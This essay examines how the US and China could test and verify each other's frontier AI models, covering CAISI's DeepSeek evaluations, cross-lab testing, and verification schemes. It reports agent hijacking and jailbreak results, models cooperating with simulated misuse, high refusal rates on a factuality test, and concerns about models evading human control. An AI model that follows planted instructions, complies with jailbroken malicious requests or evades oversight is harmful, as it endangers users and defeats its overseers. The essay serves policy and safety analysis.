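Britain could study Huawei's code because Huawei wanted British customers. Neither the United States nor China has similar leverage over the other's AI developers, so neither can insist on seeing an unreleased model. The American government does test released Chinese models. It can do this because Chinese companies publish many of them for download, and anyone with enough computing power can run them.

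### American evaluations of DeepSeek

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the American government. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of frontier models from China. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released in September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. CAISI used 19 public and private benchmarks, and the best American model led on almost all of them.

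In its security tests, CAISI planted instructions meant to divert AI agents from their users' tasks. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on American frontier models. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique to get round the models' safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models.

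A Chinese laboratory could download R1-0528 and check these figures if it had CAISI's requests and grading rules. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Communist Party narratives as the American models. That finding would be much harder to settle, because somebody has to decide which narratives are misleading, and the Chinese government would give little weight to an American agency's decision.

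Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, introduced the results by saying that "American AI dominates". NIST describes CAISI as a key part of its work to advance American leadership in AI. CAISI has no commercial relationship with DeepSeek to protect, but it works for a government that wants DeepSeek's competitors to win. Its measurements may still be right, but outsiders have good reason to want to repeat them.

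NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) is more restrained and describes its method in more detail. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw any results, ran the model with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to rule out a faulty set-up. It concluded that V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier, whereas DeepSeek's own figures suggest a gap of about two months. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved on five of the nine benchmarks.

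| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 | Who has the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96 | 91 | 90 | Public |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81 | 79 | 74 | Public |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78 | 60 | 44 | CAISI |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | 79 | 63 | 46 | The ARC Prize Foundation and a few others |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71 | 46 | 32 (estimated from part of the test) | CAISI, which selected them from a university platform |

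DeepSeek V4 came within seven points of GPT-5.5 on the two public benchmarks but fell more than 30 points behind on the other three. One explanation is that developers can prepare a model for public questions, so only unseen ones measure its real ability. The other three benchmarks may also measure skills in which American models are stronger, or CAISI may have built tests that happen to suit American models. An outsider who could run PortBench might be able to tell these explanations apart, but CAISI keeps it private so that developers cannot train on it.

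The eight-month figure also depends on a statistical model borrowed from school testing. It gives each AI model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time. CAISI gave equal weight to five fields. V4 nearly matched the American models in mathematics but trailed badly in cybersecurity, so other reasonable weights could have produced a shorter or longer lag.

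Other laboratories can repeat much of this work by downloading V4, using the public benchmarks and copying the limits that CAISI set on each attempt. They may still get different scores, since CAISI says its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, software and budgets. CAISI also reported that V4 cost less to use than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. An agency that only wanted to make DeepSeek look bad would probably not have published that result.

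### Who tests AI services in China

A Chinese agency could not easily test American models such as GPT-5.5 the way CAISI tested DeepSeek V4. Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access to their models in China, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), and they do not publish the weights of their best models, so a Chinese tester would need the companies' permission.

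Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Technical requirements from 2024, which later became a national standard, let the company do the assessment itself or hire a third party. The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions that it should not answer. The Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) and its local offices then review the results and test the model themselves before approving the service.

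The 2024 requirements don't restrict who may own the third party, so a foreign-owned firm could in principle help a company prepare, but it would have no part in the regulator's own tests, which decide the outcome. China has long been stricter in information security. Its 2007 rules on protecting important computer systems require testing bodies to be established in mainland China with Chinese capital and to employ only Chinese citizens. That goes further than the American rule on radio laboratories, which covers ownership but not the citizenship of staff. If Beijing applied the 2007 approach to frontier AI, no American evaluator could qualify.

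These procedures mostly concern what a service tells the public. It is less clear who in China would test whether a model can help design a pathogen or escape human control. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes several agencies with a stake in AI safety, none of them clearly empowered to evaluate frontier risks. The China AI Safety and Development Association, described in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), is the country's counterpart to the British and American institutes. It brings together existing research organisations and does not regulate anyone. To exchange test results with China, the American government would first have to find out which organisation's results counted as China's.

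### Companies testing each other

Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, wants AI developers to test one another's models. In July 2026 he suggested that leading developers give one another a week or two of early access to new models, with government stepping in only as a last resort, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. In September he extended the idea to China. According to Eastmoney's *想要AI更安全 先让对手来“挑刺* (2026), every developer already has tests for deception or help with nuclear and biological weapons, and Musk wants each new model to go through the other companies' tests before release. The testers would use the model through a programming interface (API), so they would never hold a copy. If the developer ignored a problem they found, the testers could publicly call the release unsafe.

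Musk thinks no new law is needed, because a developer that released a model after such a warning would face enormous liability if the model caused harm. The argument works best between American companies. An American jury might discount a warning from a Chinese competitor that stood to gain from a delay, and a Chinese court might discount an American competitor's warning for the same reason.

Anthropic and OpenAI have already tried a limited form of testing between rivals. In August 2025 they published the results of tests on each other's released models. Each company used its internal safety tests, with some of the models' external safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more willing than its own to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in a test for invented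 facts, while its own reasoning models answered more questions and made more mistakes. Each company tested for faults it took seriously and found some that the other's routine testing might have treated as minor.

Early in 2026, the two companies and their lawyers discussed a firmer arrangement, a legally binding agreement for each company to test the other's models. The talks were first reported in The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. According to Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, each would have had API access to the other's commercial models but not to unreleased ones, and both promised not to keep the other's data. They abandoned the plan for reasons that nobody has made public. It would have required much less than Musk asked for, and the two companies are in the same city and under the same courts.

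Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, lists objections that may have influenced the lawyers. A tester learns where a competitor's safeguards break. A written warning becomes evidence in any later lawsuit, so a company that joins a voluntary scheme takes on a risk that companies outside it avoid. Two dominant companies that certify each other could also raise the cost of entry for smaller ones without making models much safer. Ehsan writes for investors and is guessing at the companies' motives, but the risk of lawsuits is a good reason to think a voluntary scheme would not last.

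The hardest objection to American and Chinese companies testing each other's models is the risk of distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. On 8 September 2026, a week before Musk's proposal, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this in "malicious campaigns". *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba among the six and reports that China called the accusation groundless. Musk's plan would have American developers give the same companies access to their newest models. Limiting the number of questions testers could ask would reduce the risk, since a safety test usually needs far fewer answers than distillation does, but it would also make the tests less thorough.

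### What the two governments settled

The US and Chinese governments have agreed to keep talking and to tell each other about incidents, but neither has promised to let the other test its models or to accept the other's test results.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called their exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". After President Xi's visit to Washington later that week, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet again by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, notes that neither side agreed to slow anything down. Before the talks, Trump had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

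The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails", and Bessent said that they wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. jacquesthibs (2026) points out in *Trump on superintelligence* that China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little. The guardrails could include tests, but neither government has said that they do.

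An incident channel is easier to agree on than testing because the sender decides what to report. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that such a channel requires the two countries to accept that both are vulnerable, but does not require strategic trust. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, wondered whether the countries would use it and noted that it leaves out private companies. Leaving them out would matter more for testing because companies hold most of the models. A government that promised access would need the companies' cooperation or a law to compel it.

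*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a sequence that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed to the UN Security Council in September. Governments would start with something every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify one another's commitments, and then create a global alert system. Washington and Beijing have instead started with alerts, the last step in his sequence.

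### From an aim to a checkable claim

Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, a group of Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026). They draw lessons from past cooperation and examine how to turn governance goals into concrete claims that a rival can check. They consider oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification complementary but not equally mature.

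Nuclear arms control offers two precedents that point in different directions. The first is the 1963 treaty in which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could check from a distance. The treaty left out underground tests because, according to War on the Rocks, they needed intrusive verification. Washington wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and Moscow offered no more than three.

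Bucknall and Siddiqui (2025) cite a more hopeful case, the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. Soviet scientists used their own instruments to measure an American nuclear explosion in Nevada, and a month later American scientists did the same for a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. The two governments could then debate a method that both had tried, and in 1990 they ratified a 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests. Siddiqui also co-wrote the 2026 paper, which calls for research on verification tools that both countries can trust.

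Seismometers in other countries can detect a large underground nuclear test, but nothing outside a data centre shows that a model inside it has learned to design a virus. The United States and China would also have to agree on what to check. Reuters' *China, US share AI-control concerns but favour different safeguards* (2026) reported that both worry about losing control of AI but prefer different remedies.

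Suppose they start with Amodei's example and agree that frontier models should not help anyone make a biological weapon. Nobody can check that as it stands. An inspector could check the following claim:

*The model with this digital fingerprint, running with the safeguards that customers get, gives a usable answer to no more than 1 per cent of 1,000 agreed questions about making dangerous pathogens, when testers try each question in 20 agreed ways.*

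The wording specifies the model, its configuration, the test, the testers' effort and the pass mark. But a model could pass and still fail when asked in a twenty-first way, and the claim does not cover models the developer has not declared. Negotiators would have to decide whether such a narrow claim was worth having, and they would probably need several.

### One claim checked in three ways

Imagine that an American developer makes this claim and China wants to check it.

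**Oversight** would rely on Chinese inspectors visiting the developer's office, where they would compare the model's fingerprint with the declared one, watch engineers run the questions and read the answers. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes much broader access for a joint slowdown, with American and Chinese inspectors placed inside AI companies to look for forbidden work. It argues that this "low-tech" method is feasible now, without waiting for years of research on secure hardware.

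That is probably true of the technology. However, the inspectors would see which questions got past the safeguards and how the model answered them, and they would remember this after they left. Unlike the old accounts that American inspectors read in Hong Kong, this information would concern a current product. The inspectors would also see only what the developer showed them.

**Proof** replaces the inspector with a program. The two sides would write it together, and each would read every line. It would take the developer's model and China's questions, run the test, and release only the score, perhaps "7 out of 1,000". The developer would not see the questions, and China would see neither the model nor its answers. Lawfare points out that, unlike a human inspector, a program can be checked by all parties down to the last byte to confirm that it keeps nothing it does not need. OpenMined, a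 nonprofit that develops privacy tools, has demonstrated the idea with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute. They inspected code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation.

Chinese researchers are interested in this approach too. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary published by Tsinghua University, Dong argues for tests that third parties can repeat and for tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. Dong notes that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data.

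The organisations in the OpenMined demonstration wanted it to succeed. Rival states would have to run the program on a computer that neither side could secretly read, and an intelligence agency could attack the machine itself, for instance by extracting its keys or using a laser to change what it computes. The program would also need another AI model to grade which answers are "usable", and AI graders did not always agree with human ones in the joint tests by allied institutes. Finally, the score describes a single run, and the developer could give customers a different model the next day.

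Infrastructure that monitors the data centres where the model runs could address that last problem. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a scheme in which data centres would install special-purpose verification hardware. The two countries would also build a data centre that both had verified, where they could run computations without exposing private data.

In the pathogen example, devices at the edge of the developer's data centre would record a fingerprint of everything that went in and came out. Inspectors would pick some of these exchanges at random and rerun them in the shared data centre on the model that had passed the test. If the answers matched, customers had been getting the tested model. Suppose the developer secretly used another model for a share s of its traffic. If its answers differed recognisably, the chance that n random reruns would expose it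 is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If s is 1 per cent, rerunning 300 exchanges would catch the substitution about 95 per cent of the time. But the inspectors would need the text of those exchanges, so some customers' conversations would have to enter a building that China had helped to verify.

Infrastructure is the least mature of the three. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, 2025) describes six layers of verification and finds that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the parts. Each side would also suspect chips designed by the other. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) aims to address this by recording a cluster's traffic without a processor that both sides trust. Developers have some interest in such tools. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* reports that in July 2026 leading figures from the major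 companies asked the US government to support work on pacing AI development.

None of this would reveal a model trained in secret. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that a country could detect a hidden facility with the power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but the estimate relies on a single analysis, and the smallest detectable size remains unknown. It also leaves open how the United States and China would verify each other's domestic enforcement, and warns that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may get in the way before technical ones do. Employees could expose some secret training. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protection as a separate method, alongside audits, software and hardware. But a Chinese or American engineer who reported a secret project to the rival government would risk prosecution for espionage, so the protection would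 have to come from the engineer's own government.

### Whether anyone would believe a rival

The strongest reason to keep a rival's testers out is that a thorough test produces the information an attacker wants. A tester who finds a way round a model's safeguards can use it as well as report it. The test questions are also sensitive, because a good list of questions about pathogens shows what the people who wrote it know about making pathogens. Keeping the model's weights on the developer's computers doesn't protect the findings or the questions.

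Bias is harder to prevent than theft because it need not involve any dishonesty. A team that expects to find danger will keep testing after another would have stopped. Chance can also make honest teams disagree. If a model's true failure rate is 1 per cent, one team that draws 1,000 questions might count 6 failures and another 14, so the model could pass one test and fail the other. Two allied institutes would probably attribute the difference to chance, but Washington and Beijing might each accuse the other of cheating.

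The argument for having a rival country check a model is that the rival is the one that needs convincing. Few people in Washington will rely on a Chinese institute's finding that a Chinese model is safe, and Beijing will treat CAISI's approval of an American model the same way. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint makes sense only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. On this view, the two countries don't need to trust each other, but each needs a source of confidence, and a country is most likely to believe its own experts.

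A rival's findings are more believable when they favor the model. CAISI had little to gain from reporting that DeepSeek V4 was cheap, so that result is more convincing than its finding that V4 lagged by eight months. A developer's home institute, by contrast, is most credible when it reports a fault. If CAISI and a Chinese institute both passed a model, or both failed it, outsiders would therefore have good reason to accept the result. However, a government that found a serious weakness in a rival's model might declare the model sound so that its spies could exploit the weakness, which would leave the home institute's test as the only protection.

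Even an accurate test may not change a decision to ban a model. Britain banned Huawei's 5G equipment partly because of what China might do in future, and a Chinese model that passed every American test could be banned for the same reason.

### Joint teams, neutral hosts and repeatable tests

A joint team of American and Chinese testers could reduce the risk of bias. They would agree on the questions, the number of attempts and the grading rules in advance, then grade the same answers separately and publish any disagreement. The Joint Verification Experiment took a broadly similar approach. The team would still need the developer's consent, and American companies that accuse Chinese firms of distillation are unlikely to give it for an unreleased model.

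A third country could host the tests, so that neither rival had to admit the other's officials to its companies. Singapore, for example, has led joint tests among allied institutes. The host would have to protect the test material from both powers' intelligence services, which would be difficult for a small state. It would also have to stay acceptable to both powers, and fewer countries will look neutral as they join separate bodies. China does not belong to the network of allied institutes, and in July 2026 it launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

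When anyone can download a model and repeat a test on it, countries don't have to agree on who runs the test. A Brazilian university could settle an argument about CAISI's score for DeepSeek V4 by running the same benchmark. But public questions soon end up in training data. To avoid this, CAISI could keep its questions secret until after a test, but publish a cryptographic fingerprint of them beforehand. Once it released the questions, outsiders could confirm that it had not changed them to suit the result and could rerun the test themselves, although CAISI would have to write new questions for the next model. This would work for a benchmark like PortBench, but not for questions about pathogens, which nobody should publish.

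Washington and Beijing could therefore begin by testing open models with harmless questions. CAISI and a Chinese institute could each run the same tests on DeepSeek V4 and on gpt-oss, which OpenAI has released for download, and compare their scores before either published a verdict. This would show how much two competent teams' results differ when they measure the same thing, without revealing secrets to either side. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign-policy think tank, recommends a related exchange of methods for detecting dangerous capabilities, through the official dialogue or, for less sensitive subjects, through meetings of non-government experts. Methods for testing whether a model can evade human control would be good ones to share, since both governments say they want to prevent such evasion and neither gains if the other's tests miss it.
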